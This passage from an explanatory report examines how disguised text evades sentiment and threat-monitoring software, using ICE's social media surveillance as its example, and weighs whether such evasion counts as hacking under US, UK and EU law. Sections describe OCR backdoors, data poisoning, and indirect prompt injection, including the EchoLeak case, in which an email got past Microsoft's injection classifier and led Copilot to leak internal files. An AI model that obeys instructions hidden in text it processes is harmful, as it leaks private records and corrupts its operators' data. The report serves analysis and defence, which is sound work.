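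Sentiment measurement does little to distinguish threats from complaints. One woman wrote on X that "All ICE Agents need to be put down like the dogs they are", and agents visited her home about four months later. A sentiment program would label her post negative, but it would also label "ICE ruined our town" negative. It might label "Looking forward to meeting your lovely family tonight, officer" positive. US law protects angry exaggeration but not true threats, and telling them apart depends on context and meaning, which a score of positive, negative or neutral doesn't capture.

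### One missed post and a weekly index

A missed post affects ICE's two jobs very differently. If a search for threats has a recall of 80%, it misses any given threat with a probability of 20%. If the misses are independent, the chance of finding all of three threats is 0.8³, or 51%. Reading a million other posts correctly doesn't compensate for missing a threat. Average recall may also be a poor guide to how well the search finds threats that writers have deliberately disguised.

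A sentiment index combines thousands of posts, so a single miss hardly changes it. A common index subtracts the negative posts *N* from the positive ones *P* and divides by the total, including the neutral posts *U*:

net score = 100 × (*P* − *N*) / (*P* + *U* + *N*).

In a hypothetical week, people write 100,000 posts about an agency. Of these, 30,000 are negative, and 6,000 of the negative posts evade the software. The effect depends on how those posts evade it.

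| What the software does with the 6,000 posts | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Total | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads them correctly | 40,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 | +10.0 |
| Misses the agency's name | 40,000 | 30,000 | 24,000 | 94,000 | +17.0 |
| Scores them as neutral | 40,000 | 36,000 | 24,000 | 100,000 | +16.0 |
| Scores them as positive | 46,000 | 30,000 | 24,000 | 100,000 | +22.0 |

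The result in the last row is the hardest to produce with hidden characters. In Pajola and Conti's tests, these characters mostly made hateful tweets look less negative without making them look like praise. ICE's weekly total of negative references is a cruder measure than the index, and drops from 30,000 to 24,000 in all three cases of evasion.

The net score would rise by one point if the software missed the name in about 900 negative posts, or if it classified 1,000 negative posts as neutral or 500 as positive. Missing the name raises the score only if the missed posts are disproportionately negative. If the software missed the name in a fifth of all posts regardless of tone, it would count 32,000 positive, 24,000 neutral and 24,000 negative posts. The score would still be +10, but the negative total would be 6,000 too low.

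Many analysts care more about the change from week to week, which a steady miss rate leaves mostly intact. If the software always misses a fifth of negative posts, a 10% rise in criticism still appears as a 10% rise in the count. But the trend becomes misleading if the miss rate changes. Suppose a protest raises the number of negative posts from 30,000 one week to 36,000 the next, while the spread of a new nickname for the agency raises the share the software misses from a fifth to a third. The software counts 24,000 negative posts in both weeks, so the analyst sees no increase.

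### What an audit can restore

An agency can correct the total without finding every missed post. In an audit, people read a random sample and compare their own labels with the software's. Suppose they judge 400 posts in the sample to be negative, and the software had labelled 320 of those negative. Its recall on negative posts is 320/400, or 80%. Dividing the software's total by the recall gives

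24,000 / 0.80 = 30,000,

which is the true number.

This assumes that every post the software labeled negative was negative. If the audit finds that only 90% were, the analyst first multiplies by 0.90, and the estimate becomes 24,000 × 0.90 / 0.80 = 27,000.

To restore the net score, the analyst also has to know how the software labeled the missing posts. If it labeled them positive, raising the negative total to 30,000 gives a score of about +15, because the same 6,000 posts are still counted as positive. Moving them from positive to negative brings the score back to +10. The readers who do the audit can see which wrong label each post received.

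With a sample of 400 negative posts, the standard error of the recall is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 percentage points, so the true recall probably lies between 76% and 84%. The number of negative posts would then be roughly 28,600 to 31,500, and the net score would be between +8.5 and +11.4 if the 6,000 had passed as neutral. Since 30% of the posts are negative, the auditors would have to read about 1,330 to find 400, which one person could do in a few days.

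The correction fails if the auditors sample only posts that the software has linked to the agency. That sample would exclude posts in which the software missed the name, so the audit would find a recall of 100% and leave the total at 24,000. The auditors would need a sample drawn without using the name, such as all posts from randomly chosen accounts. If the 100,000 posts about the agency were scattered among a billion others, the auditors would have to read some 13 million posts to find 400 negative ones. They could read fewer by choosing accounts that often discuss immigration, but that sample might miss the people who use a new nickname.

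The audit also fails if the auditors can't read the disguise. They will read a homoglyph correctly without noticing it, but an auditor who doesn't know the latest algospeak will make the same mistake as the software, so the audit won't catch the error.

An old audit can also make the estimate inaccurate. If recall falls from 80% to 60% after the audit, the software counts 18,000 of the 30,000 negative posts. Dividing that count by the outdated 0.80 gives 22,500, which is a quarter too low.

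Correcting a count with the average recall can also give the right total but the wrong count for a particular group. Suppose 22,500 of the negative posts are in English, with a recall of 90%, and 7,500 are in Spanish, with a recall of 50%. The software finds 24,000 of the 30,000 posts, an overall recall of 80%, so dividing by 0.80 gives the correct total. But it finds only 3,750 of the Spanish posts, and dividing that by 0.80 gives about 4,700. An agency that relied on this estimate to learn how Spanish speakers felt about it would undercount their negative posts by more than a third.

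An audit might show that the software misses one threat in five, but it can't identify a particular missed threat unless that post is in the sample.

### Miscounts when nobody is hiding

Software can miscount words even when nobody is trying to evade it. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) examines this problem in corpus linguistics, which studies language by counting words in large collections of text. The material included a year of Instagram posts by 13 fashion brands. Companies and ordinary users often mix emojis into their sentences and write in decorative letters, which look like a different typeface but have their own Unicode codes.

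His example is "No matter what, love is love!" with emojis added and the last word in decorative letters. A person counts eight units, treating each emoji as a word. The program AntConc counted nine, and two others, LancsBox X and Sketch Engine, counted 13.

The extra units appear because many emojis, such as a woman juggling, are several characters joined by an invisible one. Di Cristofaro gave each program a list of 5,034 emojis, which should have produced 5,034 different units. AntConc produced 2,489, LancsBox X 1,627 and Sketch Engine 3,872, and some of those were fragments.

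He then tested 8,160 characters, including many decorative ones. LancsBox X left out 888 of them. AntConc left out 6,160, though its users can change which characters count as part of a word. Sketch Engine converts most decorative letters to plain ones and did much better, but it skipped some of the rarer sets.

These lists give rare characters the same weight as common ones, so AntConc's result doesn't mean that it would lose three quarters of the words in real posts. Di Cristofaro tested how research tools count units, and didn't test sentiment scoring or monitoring products. The results do show that a name in decorative letters can disappear from a count even when the writer only wanted it to look elegant, so a fall in recall isn't proof of evasion. If a protest movement or fan club adopts a decorative style, the software can also miss more in that group's posts than in others, even if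 nobody intended it.

His remedy is to put spaces around the emojis, replace each with its official name and then normalise the letters. Normalising first would change 31 emojis into something else, such as the trademark emoji into the letters "TM". He also suggests keeping a record of the original characters. With that record, a monitoring agency could score the cleaned text and still see later who had used unusual letters. But this form of normalisation doesn't turn a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin one, so it works better on decorative text than on deliberately disguised text.

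### RAND's doubts about the threat

Pajola and Conti had suggested that terrorists could hide web pages from counter-terrorism software. In a study for the US military, the research organisation RAND examined whether such attacks would matter much in practice. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagined an enemy trying to hide a valuable object from software that analyses camera images, radar and intercepted speech. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the military than academic research implies, though they didn't test written text.

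Their first experiment favoured the attacker. They trained a small image classifier that labelled 73% of its test pictures correctly. An attacker with full knowledge of the model cut this to 8%. One who knew neither its design nor its training data, and had to build a substitute model from other pictures, still cut it to 18%. The attacks on OCR, by contrast, mostly worked poorly on programs they weren't made for.

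The attack became much harder outdoors. Zhang and colleagues calculated patterns to confuse object-detection software, printed them and used a drone to film a Jeep carrying them. The patterns had reduced detection almost to zero in a digital test, but in the real footage they stopped working when the drone rose above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve them. To work against an aircraft at a realistic distance, the patterns would have to be at least the size of football fields. Even a pattern that worked in 99% of video frames would let the software recognise the vehicle every 3.3 seconds.

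The speech experiment is closer to monitoring posts. A program identified Mandarin speakers with an average accuracy of 82%. A computed change that listeners can't hear lowered this to 70%, and plain static lowered it to 56%. Reducing the sampling rate (the number of times per second that a recording measures the sound) is a cruder method that requires no knowledge of the model, but it lowered accuracy the most, to 32%. Listeners didn't notice a 10% reduction in the sampling rate. The comparison is a little unfair because the computed change was meant to disrupt transcription, not speaker identification.

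The main reason for RAND's reassuring conclusion doesn't apply to typed posts. Zhang and colleagues assumed that an enemy who couldn't break into the military's network to alter digital images would have to rely on paint and paper. But a person who writes a post supplies the digital text. Distance and camera angle can't affect a homoglyph, and tests with text messages have shown that it can reach a phone intact. Images of text are a middle case, because platforms may shrink or compress them.

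Two other findings do apply here. First, a single success isn't enough for someone who has to keep hiding. If each disguised post has a 99% chance of evading the software, independently of the others, a person who writes 100 of them still has a 63% chance that the software reads at least one. Second, people often have easier and more reliable ways to hide. ICE's own privacy assessment lists not posting and limiting who can see the posts. Someone secretly planning an attack can do either. Evasion is more useful to people who want the public to read their posts, such as campaigners, critics and anyone who makes threats openly to frighten others.

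Neither the RAND study nor the reporting on ICE describes a confirmed case in which evasion misled an intelligence assessment. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because an agency may not notice a missed post, and one that did would have good reasons to keep quiet. But without a confirmed case, the claim that evasion is a serious threat to intelligence rests on laboratory results and inference. The claim is best supported for simple automated counts and weaker for investigations that also involve people and other evidence.

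### Human readers and other sources

In RAND's scenario, people check every object the software reports. This removes false alarms but doesn't catch misses, because nobody checks what the software didn't report. The same would be true if officers reviewed only flagged posts.

Officers who review the flagged posts would have to remove many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100,000 posts are real threats, and the software finds 8 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The officers receive about 1,008 posts, and about 1,000 of them are harmless. A careful officer can dismiss these, but the agency may already have stored the writers' names. To find the two missing threats, somebody would have to read the other 99,000 or so posts.

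Human readers could not monitor posts at full scale, so monitoring depends on software, and evasion exploits that dependence. Zignal's software can reportedly process 8 billion posts a day. If a person can read 50 posts a minute, as the Weibo researchers assumed for censors, reading that many would take more than 330,000 people working eight-hour days. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, quoted in Reader Supported News' *ICE Is Building a Social Media Panopticon*, criticizes automated tools for letting the government monitor opinions "on a scale that was never possible with human review alone".

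Other sources can make up for a misread post if they fail for different reasons. If three sources each independently miss a threat 20% of the time, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If all three depend on the same keyword list, one disguised word can get past them all, and the chance that all three miss the threat stays at 20%. A report from a neighbour or a worried reader of the post is more independent than a second subscription to similar software.

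Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a 2018 accident in which an experimental Uber car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had cameras, radar and lidar (a laser-based distance sensor), but two of the three systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. The software also changed its classification of her at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded its record of her movements each time. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping such a record even when the label changes. A monitoring agency could similarly keep an account's earlier posts together, so that it can still link a new post to them when a name is unreadable.

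ScheerPost's *Always Watching* (2025) lists ICE tools that match faces, map people's social networks and trace where they have been. These tools don't depend on reading words, so a homoglyph (a look-alike character) in a post doesn't affect them. They could help an investigator who already has a suspect, but they wouldn't correct a weekly count of complaints that missed the altered posts.

### When the disguise attracts attention

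A disguise can also draw attention to its user. In RAND's radar test, metal reflectors on vehicles lowered a detection score from 57% to 32%, but they appeared as bright spots that would make an analyst look more closely. Retraining the software on such images brought the score back to 56%. In the speech test, a statistical plot clearly separated recordings with crude changes from ordinary audio, but recordings with the computed change were much harder to distinguish.

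An agency could likewise search for posts with unusual characters and have people read them. Once it finds a new disguise, it can probably repair its software quickly. Zhang and colleagues estimate that technical fixes to military systems would take days or weeks to develop and hours to deploy. They add that the time needed to notice an attack varies greatly, depending partly on luck and on how often people make spot checks.

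Such a search would also find many people who aren't hiding anything. The joined emojis in Di Cristofaro's test contain an invisible character, and fashion brands use decorative letters to sell clothes. If one ordinary post in 50 has either feature, and one post in 1,000 contains a deliberate disguise, a rule that flags both features will select about 20 ordinary posts for every disguised one. A narrower rule, such as flagging a word only if it mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters, would flag fewer ordinary posts but miss more disguises.

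Even a correct match shows only that someone disguised the text. The writer might be planning violence, avoiding a platform's moderation, playing with fonts or criticising the government without wanting to appear in its files. Under the terms ICE set in 2025, a suspicious post could lead a contractor to look up the writer's employer and relatives. If the agency treated unusual characters alone as suspicious, it could start the same search on someone who had only used a decorative typeface.

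## Evasion and data breach: the technical and legal difference

Whether an agency can reasonably treat the writer of a disguised post as a hacker depends on what the disguise did to the agency's system. Security specialists describe harm to a system as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data, integrity means that data and programs are correct and free of tampering, and availability means that the system works when its users need it.

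Replacing a letter in "Iverson" with a look-alike harms only the integrity of the system's output. It doesn't violate confidentiality, as copying an agency's archive of posts does, or attack availability, as flooding the agency's server until it stops responding does.

### Where NIST places each attack

NIST's 2025 taxonomy sorts attacks on machine learning under almost the same headings: availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. It mostly uses "privacy" instead of "confidentiality", following researchers in the field. Evasion is an integrity violation that happens while a finished model is in use.

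Privacy attacks, like evasion, happen while a model is in use, but the attacker wants information. An attacker who queries a model may be able to reconstruct examples from its training data, find out whether a particular record was among them, or copy the model itself. If an agency trained a model on confidential files, such an attack could expose their contents without anyone opening the files.

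Poisoning happens earlier, during training, and can harm either integrity or availability. In a 2008 experiment that NIST describes, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate emails. A filter trained on these messages began to block legitimate mail, which could have made the filter useless. Targeted poisoning instead changes a model's answers for only a few chosen inputs.

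A backdoor is a form of poisoning that makes a model fail only when an input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. The attacker has to influence the training and later submit an input with the trigger. Submitting that input looks like evasion, but it works only because someone has already poisoned the model's training.

The backdoored OCR model mentioned earlier, from *Invisible Threats*, shows how much control this can take. The researchers made 5,000 pictures of sentences from Shakespeare and put a small mark on or beside the letter "a" in some of them, as the trigger for an invisible character. They report a success rate of about 90%, but they calculated it as

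success = (*T* + *A*) / 2,

where *T* is the share of marks the program recognised and *A* is its accuracy on the visible text. A program with no backdoor recognises no marks, but if it reads the text perfectly, it still scores 50%. A score of 90% therefore means that the program recognised at least 80% of the marks. Reaching that score took marks in more than half of the training pictures. A company that supplies a doctored model could arrange this, but an outsider who slips a few pictures into someone else's collection couldn't.

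NIST groups attacks by their effects, so similar inputs can fall under different headings. It counts attacks that waste a model's time and energy as attacks on availability, which would include the page that made DeepSeek-OCR repeat itself. A page that changes one name in the transcription is an integrity violation.

### Four questions to ask about an incident

Four questions distinguish evasion from a breach. Did anyone get past an access control, such as a password or a limit on who may open a file? Did stored data reach someone with no right to it? Did anyone change stored data? Would a correct reading of the original recover the truth?

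| Incident | Access control crossed? | Stored data disclosed? | Stored data altered? | Does re-reading recover the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post with look-alike letters | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scan that its sender doctored before submitting it | No | No | No | Yes, if a person can still read it |
| Poisoned image in a public training collection | Usually not | No | The collection, and through it the model | Yes, with a person or a clean model |
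| Backdoored OCR model that the operator installed | Usually not | No | Not the images, but new transcriptions are faulty | Yes, but not with the same model |
| Hidden instructions that make an AI agent disclose records | Yes, through the agent's permissions | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes, but the records are already out |
| Stolen archive | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Nothing was misread, and the records are already out |

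For evasion, the answer to the first three questions is no and the answer to the fourth is yes. For a breach, the answer to at least one of the first three is yes, and re-reading the text can't make a disclosed record secret again.

Whether an altered file involves a breach depends on who did what to it, as well as on the file itself. The doctored email images that made Tesseract read "Terry" as "Jerry" would involve no breach if the sender had altered them before sending, but they would be part of one if an intruder had replaced the originals in an agency's archive with them. Re-reading would then help recover the original text only if the alteration fooled software but not people, or if a clean copy survived elsewhere.

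Poisoning is hard to classify as either evasion or a data breach. Anyone may be able to upload a poisoned picture to a public website, and a developer who chooses to collect it for training ends up with a faulty model even though no access control failed. An employee who added the same picture to a closed training set without permission, however, would have tampered with stored data.

The third question is also complicated, because software that misreads a post usually saves the wrong name or score in a database. The original post is intact, but the agency now stores a false entry that its own software wrote. Several of the legal arguments below depend on whether causing such an entry counts as damaging data.

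### When software obeys the text

A classifier only scores a post. A language model receives the operator's instruction and the post as one piece of text, and it may follow instructions in either. If the harbour post contained a sentence telling the software to record it as praise, the model might do so. This form of the prompt injection described earlier is called indirect because the attacker's instructions reach the model in text that somebody else gives it to process.

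An order to the model written into a complaint only partly fits the definition of evasion. The model processes the letters and words correctly but treats the order as an instruction to follow. A person reading the complaint would normally ignore an order addressed to a computer. If the only effect is a false score, the four answers are the same as for a look-alike letter, and an analyst can read the post and correct the score.

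The same sentence can cause much more harm if the model has more permissions. A program that can return only "positive", "neutral" or "negative" cannot send anyone a file. An AI agent, like the trading agent described earlier, can act on what it reads and may be able to search stored records and send messages. If it follows instructions in the text, it could look up a file and pass the contents to an outsider. NIST therefore lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy.

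An operator can't tell from an injected instruction alone whether it is a nuisance or a breach. The operator also has to know what the model could access and where its output could go.

### EchoLeak

A crafted message can lead to disclosure, as the security company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's emails and files. It named the flaw EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who had no account in the targeted organisation and could not question Copilot. The attacker could only email an employee.

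The email looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email together with internal documents, follow the instructions and leak confidential information to the attacker's server. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune* that this was the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent.

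The attacker had no right to the files and got them without stealing a password, by giving instructions to Copilot, which opened only files that the employee was allowed to open. The answers to the first two questions are therefore yes, even though the attack started with a piece of text, as evasion does. The email also had to get past a classifier that Microsoft used to detect such instructions. That step was evasion in the ordinary sense, and it made the disclosure possible.

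Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to The Decoder, Microsoft released a first fix in April, but new problems appeared in May. Microsoft completed the repair on its own servers that month, and the flaw became public on 11 June. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of attackers using prompt injection to extract data from an AI product in service. The only known attackers were the researchers who reported it. Microsoft said no customers were affected, and the entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) includes a US government assessment from 14 June that lists no exploitation. EchoLeak is good evidence that a message can cause a breach in a widely used product, but not that a breach occurred.

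### American law after Van Buren

Laws against hacking are mostly written for offenders who break in. The main American one is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which grew out of a 1984 law. Berris (2020) points out in *Cybercrime and the Law* that the CFAA is much broader than an anti-hacking law and prohibits seven kinds of conduct. The two most relevant here are obtaining information by accessing a computer without permission and sending something to a computer that damages it.

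The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's rules on access in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use. The court ruled that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because the law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, not those who misuse information they may lawfully obtain. Ohm notes in *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* that lower courts had disagreed for more than a decade about what counts as exceeding authorised access.

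On that reading, the person who wrote the harbour post hasn't broken the rules on access, because they published the post and the agency collected it. EchoLeak is different because its attacker would have obtained files closed to outsiders. A defendant could argue that Copilot did the accessing, but a court would probably see the assistant as the attacker's instrument.

*Van Buren* doesn't settle what counts as damage. The CFAA prohibits knowingly sending "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorisation. It defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data, programs, systems or information. A prosecutor could argue that a post is information, and that a false entry in an agency's database harms the integrity of its data.

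The defence would reply that the software processed a public post as its developer had designed it to. The defence could also cite a remark in *Van Buren* that the law's definition of damage focuses on technological harm, such as corrupted files. The defence seems to have the better argument, but the Supreme Court wasn't deciding a case about misread text.

### Five ways to trick a machine

Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, examined this uncertainty three years before *Van Buren*. The team of lawyers and computer scientists applied the CFAA to five invented cases:

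- A violent man buys a television advertisement containing a sound that makes his former partner's voice assistant publish her location.
- The founder of a driverless car company defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant so that its cars misread them, and someone gets hurt.
- A shoplifter wears make-up that makes face recognition take her for another person.
- Teenagers teach a public credit-scoring model that skateboarders are cautious people, and one of them gets a loan.
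- An employee questions a medical model until it reveals patients' data from its training.

They found plausible arguments for and against liability in every case. The case most like a disguised post is the shoplifter's make-up, though the post involves no theft. People can still recognise the shoplifter, and she has altered only her own appearance, just as a writer alters only their own post.

Earlier judgments support both broad and narrow readings of the CFAA. In *United States v. Mitra*, the court applied the Act to a man who had jammed an emergency dispatch system with radio signals. In another case, a court found that a flood of calls and emails could damage a company's systems. But in *United States v. Kane*, as Calo and colleagues describe it, a gambler found that a particular series of button presses made a poker machine declare him the winner. He escaped liability under the Act,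 having exploited a flaw without getting around any security measure.

Evasion looks more like Kane's button presses. The radio signals and the flood of messages harmed availability by stopping people from using a system, while a disguised post leaves the system working for everybody. However, Calo and colleagues expected courts to interpret the law more broadly when public safety was at stake, and a disguised threat might test that.

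The legal risk also depends on who operates the software. The CFAA generally requires at least $5,000 in losses or another serious harm, such as a danger to public safety. Calo and colleagues note that this requirement largely does not apply if the target is a government computer used for justice, defence or national security. A disguise intended to mislead ICE could therefore carry more legal risk than the same disguise aimed at a market-research firm. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the writer caused damage and intended to, and someone who used look-alike letters to get past a platform's moderators might never have thought about ICE.

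### Britain and the European Union

The British offence is worded more broadly. Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to do an act in relation to a computer, knowing that it is unauthorised, if the person intends to impair the operation of a computer or program or the reliability of data, or is reckless about whether the act will do so. The offender doesn't have to gain access, so the offence covers attacks that overload a website.

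A false entry in a monitoring database could impair its "reliability". In a 2002 extradition case about an attempt to extort money from Bloomberg, the High Court considered an earlier version of the offence. It held that making a computer record a message as coming from somebody who hadn't sent it impaired the reliability of the computer's data. A post with look-alike letters differs because it reaches the agency as the author wrote it, and the error arises when the agency's software interprets it.

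The prosecution would also have to prove that the act was unauthorised. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent about five million emails to a former employer. The High Court said that someone whose computer receives email normally consents to being sent it, but not to messages sent to disrupt the system. By analogy, an agency that invites messages from the public might not consent to one designed to confuse its software. The argument is weaker if the agency collects posts from a social media platform, because the writer used only the platform's computers and had permission to post there.

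The European Union's AI Act instead places duties on those who develop AI systems. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient to attacks. It lists data poisoning, model poisoning, "adversarial examples or model evasion" and "confidentiality attacks" as separate items, much as NIST does, so a developer can't meet the requirement on evasion by encrypting its database.

The article doesn't make evasion a crime. It covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which may not include a program that measures the tone of public posts. The Act also exempts systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it won't cover many intelligence agencies.

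### Whether evasion should count as hacking

The case for treating evasion as hacking is that it can cause the same harm. If the founder in the example had broken into the cars' software and caused the same crash, the CFAA would almost certainly have applied. It seems arbitrary for his guilt under that law to depend on whether he altered the code or the sign. A narrow definition of hacking may also weaken companies' incentive to build robust products. The US Federal Trade Commission takes action against companies with poor protection from hackers, and Calo and colleagues worried that it would overlook companies whose software is easy to trick.

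One argument against treating evasion as a data breach is that the person doesn't break into anything. In an interview quoted in Stanford CIS's *Hackers tricked a Tesla, and it's a sign of things to come*, Calo said of such tricks, "You're not doing it by breaking into the system." Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* likewise argues that altering an input requires no hacking of the target, and that people under authoritarian governments may use such methods for protection, as they use tools that hide their internet traffic.

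A broad rule would also be hard to limit. Calo and colleagues warn that if defacing a stop sign violated the CFAA, so might wearing make-up at an airport to avoid recognition by government cameras. The Act also punishes attempts, which raises the question of whether wearing the make-up all day would be an offence.

Researchers also have reason to worry, because the CFAA has no exception for them. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and the CFAA*, Schneier summarises a paper he co-wrote, which warns that testing the security of any system in use may violate the Act. Citizen Lab's study of WeChat and the tests of commercial sentiment services were research of this general kind. If fear of prosecution had prevented that research, the public would know much less about how such software fails.

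The case against treating disguised posts as hacking is more convincing. Drivers rely on stop signs, and the founder had no right to touch one, whereas people can spell their own posts however they like and have no duty to make them readable to a monitoring agency's software. Legislators can also punish dangerous deception without calling it hacking. Calo and colleagues recommend limiting prosecutors' discretion under the CFAA, exempting research and giving companies stronger reasons to make their products hard to trick. They admit some tension in wanting a narrow definition of hacking for prosecutions and a broad one for product safety, but point out that regulators could require products to resist tricks without classing those tricks as hacking.

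### Fraud and market abuse

A person who has not broken hacking law may still have committed fraud. NIST describes a case in which, according to US prosecutors, a man from New Jersey used wigs and fake driving licences to get past the face recognition service ID.me as part of a $2.5 million scheme to claim unemployment benefits. The alleged crime was taking the money, and the wigs were a form of evasion he used to do it.

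Some laws explicitly cover deceiving a machine. Under Britain's Fraud Act 2006, a false statement counts even if the offender submits it to a system that responds without human involvement. The Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime, separates illegal access from computer-related fraud, which can consist of entering data dishonestly for financial gain. Somebody who doctored an invoice so that software read and paid a higher amount could be guilty of fraud without having entered the company's system.

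American securities law prohibits schemes to defraud investors, and the EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits deceptive conduct that is likely to affect prices. An editor who bet against a company and then published one of the doctored headlines described earlier might break both laws. A company that only replaced a word the software counts as negative with an accurate synonym would probably not be breaking either law, because investors would still get the truth.

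These laws all require something beyond a misreading, such as dishonesty, a loss or an effect on prices. The harbour post brings its writer no money and deceives no reader, so fraud law would hardly apply.

### Correcting a reading and containing a leak

An operator that discovers evasion should find the original text, read it correctly and amend the record. It can then search for other inputs with the same disguise and estimate how many it has missed. Some evaders will have used simple methods. NIST cites a study of a commercial program that detects fraudulent web pages and sends doubtful ones to analysts. Among 4,600 of the doubtful pages, the researchers found 100 that someone had altered to fool the software, mostly by methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

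The operator must respond to a breach quickly because data may still be leaving. It has to close the route, withdraw the stolen or misused permissions, and use its logs to work out which data left and whose it was. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must normally report a breach of personal data to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected.

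A misread post doesn't normally start that clock, because no security measure has failed, but it can still create a duty to the person named. If a disguise caused the software to file a complaint about Iverson under Ellison's name, Ellison would generally have a right under the same regulation to have the false entry corrected. Police and intelligence agencies follow different rules, which often make it harder for people to learn that such an entry exists.

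Poisoning needs a third response, in which the operator has to remove the corrupted examples, retrain or replace the model, and reprocess everything the faulty model read. Backdoors are the hardest to rule out because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. NIST reports theoretical work on backdoors that no test could detect, though it isn't clear that anyone can build them in practice.

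NIST considers no current defence against prompt injection complete, so the operator should assume that some attempts will succeed. NIST suggests giving separate models different permissions, so that a model reading untrusted text can't reach private data. For example, an agency could use one model to score public posts and another to search its files. An instruction hidden in a post could then distort a score but couldn't give access to the files.

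An agency can make these corrections only if it keeps the original posts and screenshots. If it stores only the text that its software extracted, it can't re-read an image to fix a mistake. But an archive of every post and screenshot also gives an intruder more to steal.
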